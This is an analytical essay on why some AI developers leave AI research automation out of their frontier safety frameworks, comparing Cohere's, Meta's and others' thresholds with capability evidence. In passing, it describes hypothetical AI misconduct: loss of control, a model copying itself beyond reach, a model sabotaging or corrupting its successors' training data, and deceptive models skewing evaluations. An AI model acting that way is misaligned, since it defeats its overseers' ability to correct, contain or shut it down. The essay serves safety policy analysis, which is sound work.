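# Why Some AI Developers Leave AI Research Automation Out of Their Safety Frameworks

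## AI research automation as a risk, and the frameworks that omit it

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers, so that AI development speeds up or runs with little human involvement. This work includes writing training code, generating data, designing the rewards that steer a model during training, running experiments and deciding which to run next. Language models already do a good deal of it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three leading developers, think it would be dangerous for models to do nearly all of it, and they test for this ability alongside the ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI is also trying to automate this work. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* made building an automated AI researcher part of the first of the company's three main goals.

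A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer says which severe risks it tests its models for and what it promises to do when a model fails a test. A dozen companies had published one by the end of 2025. Half of them did not list AI research automation among the risks they cover, and few of those that left it out have explained why.

### Where the frameworks came from

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the idea of safety frameworks began in 2023 with METR itself, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework that September. The UK government, which was preparing to host an AI Safety Summit in November, encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand, a request it explained in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI (2023) released a beta version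 of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Google DeepMind (2024) published its framework on May 17 of the next year, and that first version already covered "machine learning R&D", its name for research automation, alongside autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

Four days later, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, to explain how they chose them, and to hold back a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds. Four more companies signed later.

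The Seoul commitments contain no list of risks. Each company decides for itself which risks are severe. It has promised to explain its thresholds to the public, but it doesn't have to explain why a risk has no threshold. A signatory can therefore leave out research automation without breaking its commitments.

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, records 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as signatories without one. IBM has only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on devices. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates over half of the published frameworks to 2025, and METR had found all twelve by March of that year. Most of the newcomers therefore apparently wrote theirs close to the February deadline.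 A company writing its first framework to meet a deadline may simply have started with the risks that others had already worked out.

### How a framework works

A developer first describes how a model could help cause a catastrophe. From that description it derives a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers further tests, safeguards or a halt. It then tests its models against the threshold before release and often during training. For example, a model crosses Amazon's weapons threshold if it gives a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The development team must then apply safeguards.

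Some developers also publish inclusion criteria, the conditions a risk must meet before it enters the framework at all. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has five:

- There must be an identifiable causal path to the harm.
- Tests must be able to measure the capability behind it.
- The harm must be severe, which OpenAI puts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
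- It must be new compared with what people could do using the tools of about 2021.
- It must be either immediate or beyond remedy once it happens.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The three without thresholds, from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA, also leave out research automation. The lack of thresholds may partly explain the omission, since developers define this danger almost entirely by how capable a model has become, and a framework without thresholds has no obvious place for it. That explanation does not account for the same omission by G42, xAI and Meta, which do set thresholds.

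The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that most frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority add harms such as large-scale unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation. A framework can cover a risk without addressing it rigorously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would still score only 54%, three times the median. Many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do. Listing research automation is therefore a fairly modest step, and omitting it is probably better evidence of what a company thinks it needs to look for than of how well it protects the public.

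### What the three leading developers test for, and why

Frameworks that cover AI research automation define the danger in two ways: by the human labour a model could replace, and by how much faster AI progress becomes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold of each kind. A model reaches the "automation" level when it can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. It reaches the "acceleration" level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates.

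A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold if it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the upper threshold if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (about four weeks for that example) and keeps up that pace for several months.

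The most exact definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Models cross Anthropic's threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of ordinary progress happen in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective gain is ninefold. A year at double speed must then bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the doubling criterion, because twice the input does not always yield twice the progress.

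All three companies have essentially the same fear, that capabilities would grow faster than people can test and govern them. Anthropic expects that automated AI research could by itself make the other threats on its list develop very quickly. Google treats it as raising several risks at once, from misuse to misalignment (models having aims their developers did not intend). OpenAI judged the risk plausible, new and potentially irremediable, and worries that its oversight would fall behind. The worst result would be loss of control, meaning people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system.

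Most of these thresholds rely on measurements from the developer's own laboratory. Google treats this as an advantage. It expects no outside group to put significantly more effort into speeding up AI research than it does, so it counts its own rate of progress as evidence. A company that has a small research staff, or that mostly adapts other developers' models, would find the same test harder to interpret.

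### The twelve frameworks compared

METR published its comparison on December 9, 2025, and the table follows its list of the risks that each framework covered at that date.

| Developer | Risks covered, as METR lists them | Research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; autonomous AI R&D; cyber operations | Named |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Named |
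| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment | Named |
| Magic | Cyberoffence; AI R&D; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Named |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | Named, as part of advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI R&D | Named |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Not named |
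| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Not named as a risk |
| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity | Not named |
| Cohere | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) | Not named |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Not named |
| NVIDIA | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination | Not named |

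The last column simplifies what the documents say. Meta's 2025 framework mentioned automated AI research, but only as an "enabling" capability that its evaluators should account for when judging how far someone could improve a model. Naver's and xAI's frameworks both cover loss of control, which a self-improving system could cause.

Several entries have changed since. Meta added research automation in April 2026, with a threshold meant to be measurable. Counting only that change, the split is now seven to five. Anthropic's 2025 thresholds began with a model able to do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. The company has since widened the category to automated research in any field where fast progress could upset international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now it tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Google merged research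 automation and misalignment into one category in April 2026 and kept both research thresholds. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. It was still working on a framework to codify its new training safeguards when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* at the end of September.

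OpenAI has also issued a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, written to match Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May and listed cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the areas covered, but did not mention self-improvement. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach, has a whole category for self-improvement, so someone who read only the May announcement might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had dropped the subject.

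Amazon, Microsoft and Magic all include AI research automation in their frameworks, though none of them is among the three leading developers and Magic is a startup that builds coding models. These cases are hard to fit into any simple explanation of why other developers omit it. Magic's threshold is a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress or can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers, and the company promised detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. Microsoft reserves the top level of its autonomy scale for a model that can run all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Amazon's threshold is a model that replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

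So size does not by itself explain an omission, and neither does being outside the leading three, though that could still be part of an explanation. Magic has a particular reason to watch for AI research automation because coding is the skill closest to AI research, and Amazon and Microsoft can pay for research on a scale that Cohere or G42 cannot. But Amazon's argument doesn't depend on its size. Amazon worries that automated research would hasten models with stronger weapons and hacking abilities, and G42, xAI and NVIDIA list those same dangers. Those three companies could reply that their ordinary weapons and cyber tests will catch such abilities whenever they appear, but that is true only as long as the testing keeps pace with the models.

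### Stated reasons, implied reasons and silence

A stated reason is one that the developer wrote down, either for leaving out research automation or for leaving out a class of risks that explicitly includes it. Leading developers have given good examples for other risks. OpenAI keeps a list of "research categories", which includes nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. It explains that these either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or don't directly cause harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for cyber operations because the company did not yet know where the threshold should be or which safeguards should follow, but it committed to keep assessing the risk. In both cases, readers learn what is missing and what would change the company's mind. Both examples also show that a developer can address a risk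 in its framework without setting a full threshold for it.

An implied reason is one inferred from a framework's scope, criteria or method. If a company assesses only how customers use its products, a reader can infer that it considers research inside a laboratory someone else's responsibility. But the company has not said so and could reject that inference. Where the documents support no such inference, it is better to call the omission unexplained than to attribute to the company an argument it never made.

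A developer's reason for leaving out research automation, stated or implied, can fail in three ways. It may be false. It may be true but not justify the exclusion. For example, the fact that today's models lack an ability is a weak reason to omit it, because a threshold is meant to be in place before a model has that ability. Or the developer may not apply the same reason to the risks it does include. Google calls research on harmful manipulation nascent and its own threshold exploratory, yet it lists the risk. A company that excluded research automation because the science is immature, but covered another risk whose science is equally immature, would need a further reason.

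Five reasons come up, some of them only by implication:

1. The risk is speculative, and a framework should deal with harms that have better evidence behind them.
2. Nobody has shown a harm pathway, the chain of causes leading from what a model can do to a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can measure a threshold for it well enough to base a decision on the result.
4. It is too early, and a later version of the framework can take the subject up.
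5. It concerns only whoever builds the most advanced models.

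## Cohere: setting aside risks it calls speculative

Cohere sells language models to businesses and governments for work such as customer support, summarising documents and searching financial records. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, published in February 2025, contains probably the most explicit reason any developer has stated for leaving out AI research automation. Cohere lists "the ability to perform autonomous research" among the capabilities for which other developers set thresholds, and explains why it does not do the same. Cohere was most likely thinking at least partly of AI research, since Google DeepMind already had a threshold for machine learning research by then, though the phrase could refer to research in any science.

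Cohere (2025) put the point more bluntly in the post that launched the framework, writing that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems that businesses and governments face today. Cohere called the framework its first published version and promised updates, but it does not seem to have issued any. In early December 2026, its website still described the February 2025 document as the first version.

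### How the argument runs

Cohere observes that some developers organise their safety work around catastrophic risks, setting capability thresholds and treating a model as unacceptably risky once it crosses one. It objects that these developers are only speculating that the risks arise at those levels. It considers the studies of these capabilities immature in their methods and not very transparent. It argues that many of them lack either a clear threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and by what steps) or a developed way of testing one. Cohere attributes this to the field being new and asks for more work on methods. In the meantime, it decides whether a model is safe to release based on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

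Cohere's argument is about the state of the evidence. It grants that long-term risks are important to consider, and it does not claim that AI systems will never automate research or that doing so would be harmless. So its reason could have been good in February 2025 and weaker later.

Cohere adds an argument about context. It rates each harm by how likely and how severe it would be among its own customers, and it gives four examples:

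| Harm | Likelihood among business customers | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory summaries of job applicants' CVs | High | High |
| Insecure code | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Code for malware | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the last two low in likelihood because employers usually control what their staff may do with company software. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot.

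The argument from context does little to explain why Cohere leaves out research automation. Cohere's examples are all about customers, but its own researchers are the people best placed to automate AI research with its models. NVIDIA relies more heavily on how its products are used, and the argument is easier to judge in its case. For Cohere, the explanation depends mainly on the claim that the evidence is too weak.

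### What can be said for the rule

A company has a limited number of people working on safety, and if they spend their time on a danger that turns out to be imaginary, they neglect harms that people are already suffering. For example, someone can lose a job because a model summarised their CV unfairly, and Cohere can point to a large body of research on that kind of failure. A badly founded threshold can also do damage by holding back a harmless model or by reassuring people about a dangerous one.

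A safety framework needs some requirement of evidence, or it would have to cover every imaginable disaster. OpenAI also asks for an identifiable causal path and a capability that tests can measure. Cohere applies its requirement fairly consistently across catastrophic risks, leaving out biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as research automation.

The rule also suits a company whose customers include banks and public agencies. Computer security engineers often work from catalogues of known weaknesses. Cohere uses two, a list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project and MITRE's ATLAS database of attacks on AI systems. An engineer can check a system against such a list, fix what fails and show the result to an auditor. An equally tidy procedure is hard to imagine for a danger that nobody has encountered.

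But security engineers prepare for attacks before they happen. Cohere itself reviews how customers use its models to find potential threats and counter them before deployment, and it hires outside testers to attempt break-ins that no criminal has yet tried. Security engineers do have a long record of similar attacks to reason from, and no such record exists for research automation. The comparison with security therefore supports Cohere in asking for evidence, but not in waiting until the harm has occurred.

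### The example from biology

Cohere criticises research in detail only when it concerns biological risk. It says that existing studies look at access to information and ignore the rest of the chain leading to an attack, and that they do not systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. Both criticisms are reasonable. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so accurate answers from a chatbot may not bring them much closer. And if a search engine turns up the same answers, the chatbot has added little.

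Neither complaint applies easily to research automation. AI research happens mostly on computers, so a tester can give a model the whole job, from proposing an experiment to interpreting the result, and check whether it produces a better system. Comparisons are also fairly easy to arrange. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, but it had the kind of comparison group that Cohere found missing from the biological studies.

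Cohere's complaint about the whole chain also applies to AI research automation, because showing that a model can do AI research does not show that anyone will be harmed as a result. This would have been a better argument for Cohere than the one from biology. It resembles the argument Meta used in 2025, when it required a pathway to catastrophe that it could simulate.

### What could enter the framework, and what could stop a release

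The word "or" in "known, measurable, or observable today" matters because a framework that required risks to be observable would exclude any risk that had not begun to happen. That requirement may be tolerable for unfair CV summaries, because a company can find the fault in early cases and correct it. It is a poor policy for loss of control, because the first case might leave nobody able to correct it.

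Taken literally, though, Cohere's rule is looser than this, because it also covers risks that are measurable but whose harm nobody has yet seen. The launch post uses the phrase "known, measured, or observable", which is narrower because "measured" means someone has already measured the risk. Cohere may not have intended any difference. Under the looser wording, Cohere should reconsider research automation once someone finds a good way to measure it.

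Cohere also doesn't exclude risks simply for being unlikely. It includes malware and child abuse material despite rating both as improbable among its customers, presumably because the harm would be so severe. Unlike research automation, malware and abuse material already exist and do undisputed damage.

Even if Cohere added research automation to its list of risks, its release test would not catch a model that had become much better at AI research. Cohere considers a model ready to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already released. It calls this its bright line, and its chief scientist makes the final decision. The test can catch a new model that writes less secure code than the last one, but an improvement in research ability does not count as a regression.

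The baseline also changes with every release, because each model is compared with the one before it. Suppose Cohere treats a 1% decline on some safety measure as insignificant, and ten successive models each decline by 1%. All ten could pass, although the last would be almost 10% worse than the model Cohere started with. With an absolute limit, Cohere would catch the cumulative decline. A relative test is understandable for a harm like bias, where nobody agrees on an acceptable absolute level, but for dangerous capabilities it amounts to having no limit.

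### What models can now do in AI research

There was much less evidence on research automation when Cohere published its framework. One common way to track it is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR estimates this by having people and models attempt the same tasks. In March 2025, a month after Cohere's framework appeared, the best time horizon was about an hour.

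Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

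Models did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. Good judgement about which research direction to take is harder to reward, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

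The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

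In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model's time horizon could grow severalfold in that range without the model improving much. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. The flat range exaggerates some of the earlier progress, but it should not affect the growth since early 2025 in the same way.

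A time horizon does not separate the ability to write code from the ability to decide what to test. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to isolate the second ability in *TasteVal*. They built eight open-ended AI research problems, covering work such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a processor commonly used for AI, and last up to 120 hours in total.

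Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the problems under the same conditions. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two worked on each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure was how much computing time a model needed to match a given score. If an expert takes 40 processor-hours and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

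The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn also estimate that the efficiency of the leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. They checked the submissions for cheating and found none in the official entries of the current leading models.

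How dramatic this looks depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only final scores, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months and no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at finding good solutions may be improving faster than their ability to find excellent ones.

TasteVal is also easier for models than work in a real laboratory would be, because every problem comes with a quick and accurate way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts never attempted the harder version, but the result is roughly what we would expect if the models depend on clear feedback. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from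 random variation.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new method. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result doesn't show that models can only recombine what people have already invented. Recombining and adjusting known methods may be what good researchers do for problems of this size. The test provides little evidence about whether models or experts would do better when a problem calls for a new idea.

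TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models to judge 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time.

Figures from inside the companies are less impressive than METR's. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that AI agents at OpenAI complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They handle 79% of the checks on training runs but fail about three quarters of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. If the hours are those a person would need, these figures imply a time horizon of a few hours, far below 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The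 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data support and 41 times longer than Google's support.

Naam is probably right that benchmarks overstate what models can do, because benchmark designers tend to choose tasks with clear instructions and a definite answer. But his objection is about how much AI research models can do. An agent at a company that develops leading models already finishes nearly half of its assigned research tasks alone, so some automation of AI research is no longer speculative.

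### More code and only slightly more software

A more serious objection is that ability on individual tasks may not lead to faster progress. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the activity of more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched it with records of their AI use. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

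Most of that gain never reached potential users of the software. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% increase in coding activity came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise. The pattern also holds within a single type of tool. For agents that work alongside a programmer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases.

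Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, and AI cannot easily stand in for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. The formula that economists usually attach to such a number shows how tight the limit is. With AI effort A and human effort H given equal weight, output is

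(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. If H then stays the same while A grows without limit, output rises only to the cube root of 2, or about 1.26. An unlimited amount of AI effort would add 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights produce a ceiling of this kind.

If AI laboratories work the same way, models could write nearly all of their code without speeding up progress much. OpenAI expects something similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because AI research has many potential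 bottlenecks.

But the ceiling exists only while some of the work still needs people. The leading developers' thresholds are mostly about models that could replace all or nearly all of their researchers, which would remove the human bottleneck. Computing power could still hold research back, though Demirer and colleagues did not study that. Their results are a good reason to expect modest gains from partial automation, but they don't reliably predict the effects of full automation.

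Some evidence also suggests that AI itself is progressing faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential material from inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for a doubling of progress, whereas Anthropic had said only that it might do so very soon. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

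Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cohere complained in 2025 that research on these capabilities lacked transparency, and it could still reasonably make that complaint.

### Capability and catastrophe

Calling research automation speculative can mean either that models may never be able to do the work, or that it need not lead to disaster if they can. Almost all of the evidence above is about whether models can do the work. It removes most of the first doubt, at least for well-defined research tasks, but bears only indirectly on the second.

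Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a related distinction in response to METR's findings at Anthropic. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than before, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. That would require better models to supply more research labour, the extra labour to add to the total research effort, and the extra effort to produce better models. Davidson has become much more confident about the supply of labour, but only slightly more confident that it will keep adding to the total effort, because laboratories may run short of computing power for experiments.

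Runaway progress would not be a catastrophe in itself, but it would become one if testing and oversight fell behind, as the leading developers fear. Neither METR's time horizons nor TasteVal can show how likely testing and oversight are to fall behind. Cohere's complaint about missing threat models is therefore still partly justified for this part of the argument.

Calling the risks speculative may not justify leaving research automation out. A company can set a threshold without being convinced that catastrophe will follow, just as a factory can install a smoke alarm without predicting a fire. Testing need not cost much either. At $282 an attempt, running a model six times on each of TasteVal's eight problems would cost about $13,500, because others have already built the problems and paid the experts. Cohere would need the cooperation of Jaffe and Sherburn, who keep the problems private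 so that models cannot train on them.

Cohere could also take a smaller step and list research automation as something it watches without setting a threshold, as OpenAI does with nuclear threats and self-replication. It already says it reviews the latest research on AI risk and uses that research to set its priorities. It has not said which finding would lead it to add research automation to the framework.

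## Meta in 2025: requiring a pathway to catastrophe that can be simulated

Meta published the conditions a risk had to meet for inclusion in its safety framework, so outsiders can check whether AI research automation meets them. Meta (2025) issued its Frontier AI Framework on February 3, 2025, shortly before the summit in France, and covered two areas: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. Meta included a risk only if it could trace a causal pathway to a catastrophe and simulate a threat scenario along that pathway, meaning a sequence of events specific enough to test. It never said that research automation failed any of its conditions, so its reason for the omission is implied.

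### Starting from the catastrophe

Meta first chose the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. It then mapped the pathways that could lead to them, wrote threat scenarios for those pathways, and listed the abilities a model would need in each scenario. Most developers with thresholds instead start from something a model can do and ask what harm might follow.

One of its outcomes is a fully automated break-in at a large company that follows security best practices. In the matching scenario, a model gets into the network, then finds and steals sensitive data, for much less than criminals charge on the black market. To do this, the model would need to solve difficult hacking puzzles as reliably as a professional. Meta tests for abilities like this first and moves on to the scenario only if the model has all of them.

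Meta describes each scenario as an essential part of a route to catastrophe, though not necessarily the whole route, so a model that cannot complete the scenario cannot cause the catastrophe that way. If the scenario would not happen without this particular model, and no safeguard reduces the risk enough, Meta stops developing the model. It then looks for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds them as further scenarios and may move the model down a level.

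Meta gave two main arguments for this method. The first was that outcomes change less than capabilities do, so thresholds based on outcomes should last longer. The second was that the method directs effort to the most urgent dangers instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks from particular capabilities". Meta gave no examples of these theoretical risks, but it may well have had research automation in mind, since that is a capability whose dangers many people would have called theoretical in early 2025.

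### What Meta wrote about autonomy

The phrase "automated AI R&D" appears once in the framework, in a passage about testing. Meta wanted its evaluators to give a model the tools that a criminal might add later, and to allow for abilities, such as automated AI research, that would make the model easier to improve. This mattered in practice because Meta often released its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download and modify. A model might be unable to help design a virus when released, but able to do enough AI research to train a better version of itself on biology papers. Evaluators who tested only the original would miss the danger. Meta therefore recognised that research automation could make its listed risks worse, but did not treat automation as a separate risk.

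The other references to autonomy are mostly about hacking and fraud, apart from a warning that deceptive models could make test results unreliable. Under future work, Meta listed better evaluations, stronger safeguards and better monitoring of open models after release, but did not mention research automation or loss of control. It did expect to add outcomes over time, perhaps in entirely new areas, and planned regular workshops with experts to look for them.

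Meta's definitions may have done as much as its criteria to keep research automation out of its framework. It defined threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use a model to cause a catastrophe. That definition covers terrorists and ransomware gangs, but not a company whose own AI systems speed up research until its staff lose track of it, because nobody is attacking anyone. In the week of publication, the Center for AI Policy complained in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that Meta had considered only misuse, which it found strange when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend of the year.

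### Research automation against the four criteria

Meta required a risk to satisfy all four of its criteria.

| Criterion | What Meta required | How research automation fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to the catastrophe, with at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate | A pathway exists, but some parts are hard to simulate |
| Catastrophic | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm | Passes if it leads to weapons of mass destruction or loss of control |
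| Net new | An outcome that nobody can bring about at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using existing tools | Passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Depends on the pathway |

The "net new" criterion causes the least trouble, since no tool available in early 2025 could run an AI laboratory without researchers.

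The "catastrophic" criterion is harder because faster research would cause harm only through what it produces. Meta could argue that its weapons and hacking tests already covered the worst products, so a separate category would count the same danger twice. This is probably the best argument for Meta's choice, but it leaves out loss of control. Meta had no test for that in 2025, so it had no way to detect a research system that had become difficult to stop.

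Research automation can meet the fourth criterion, that the harm be irremediable, but only on some pathways. A sceptic could also object that even very fast research takes weeks or months, which gives a company time to turn the machines off. Turning them off no longer works if a model has already copied itself elsewhere or a thief has taken the weights, and it may come too late if a model has corrupted its successors' training data without anyone noticing.

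AI research automation is weakest on the first criterion, which requires a pathway to catastrophe that can be simulated. In the spring of 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) still found only limited analysis of how the risks of automated AI research would arise. These risks are also hard to simulate. A tester can give a model a hacking task and watch what happens, but no test of a single model can reproduce a company failing, over months, to keep up with its own research. The nearest substitute is probably a tabletop exercise, in which people act out how a crisis might unfold.

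Still, Meta asked for only one scenario that it could simulate, covering one essential part of a pathway. Clymer and colleagues cite two sets of tests from 2024 that Meta could have used to build such a scenario, at least for a pathway that involves sabotage. One measured whether models could sabotage work at an AI developer, and the other compared AI agents with human experts at AI research.

Meta was also fairly flexible about the risks it did include. It acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too weak to give definitive figures for how much a model helps an attacker, and it left that judgement to experts and senior managers. In one of its biological scenarios, a well-funded group can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of a new biological agent, so Meta was willing to count faster research as a threat when the research was about a weapon. Presumably it treated AI research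 differently because a better AI model has many harmless uses and a dangerous pathogen has few. That distinction is sensible, but it is about how directly the research leads to harm and has little to do with whether anyone can simulate the pathway.

### Similar criteria and a different list

OpenAI adopted very similar criteria ten weeks later but reached the opposite conclusion, making AI self-improvement one of the three categories it tracks most closely. In a footnote to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI credited Meta's framework with partly informing the criteria, and the wording of "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" is almost identical.

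The two companies differ most on what makes a risk plausible. Both require a causal pathway, but Meta also requires a scenario that testers can simulate. OpenAI instead has a separate requirement that tests can measure abilities closely related to the potential harm. Research automation can meet this requirement more easily, because testers can measure how much research a model can do without re-creating a laboratory's loss of control.

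OpenAI did use its criteria to keep some risks out of its tracked categories. In 2025 it split its single category for model autonomy into three. It made self-improvement a tracked category, and moved long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and self-replication to its research list because it considered the accounts of how they would cause harm too immature. But its account of self-improvement was not very specific either. It feared a rapid acceleration that would be hard to track, with harms that would be hard to predict. A company that insisted on describing each scenario in advance might have rejected self-improvement for that reason.

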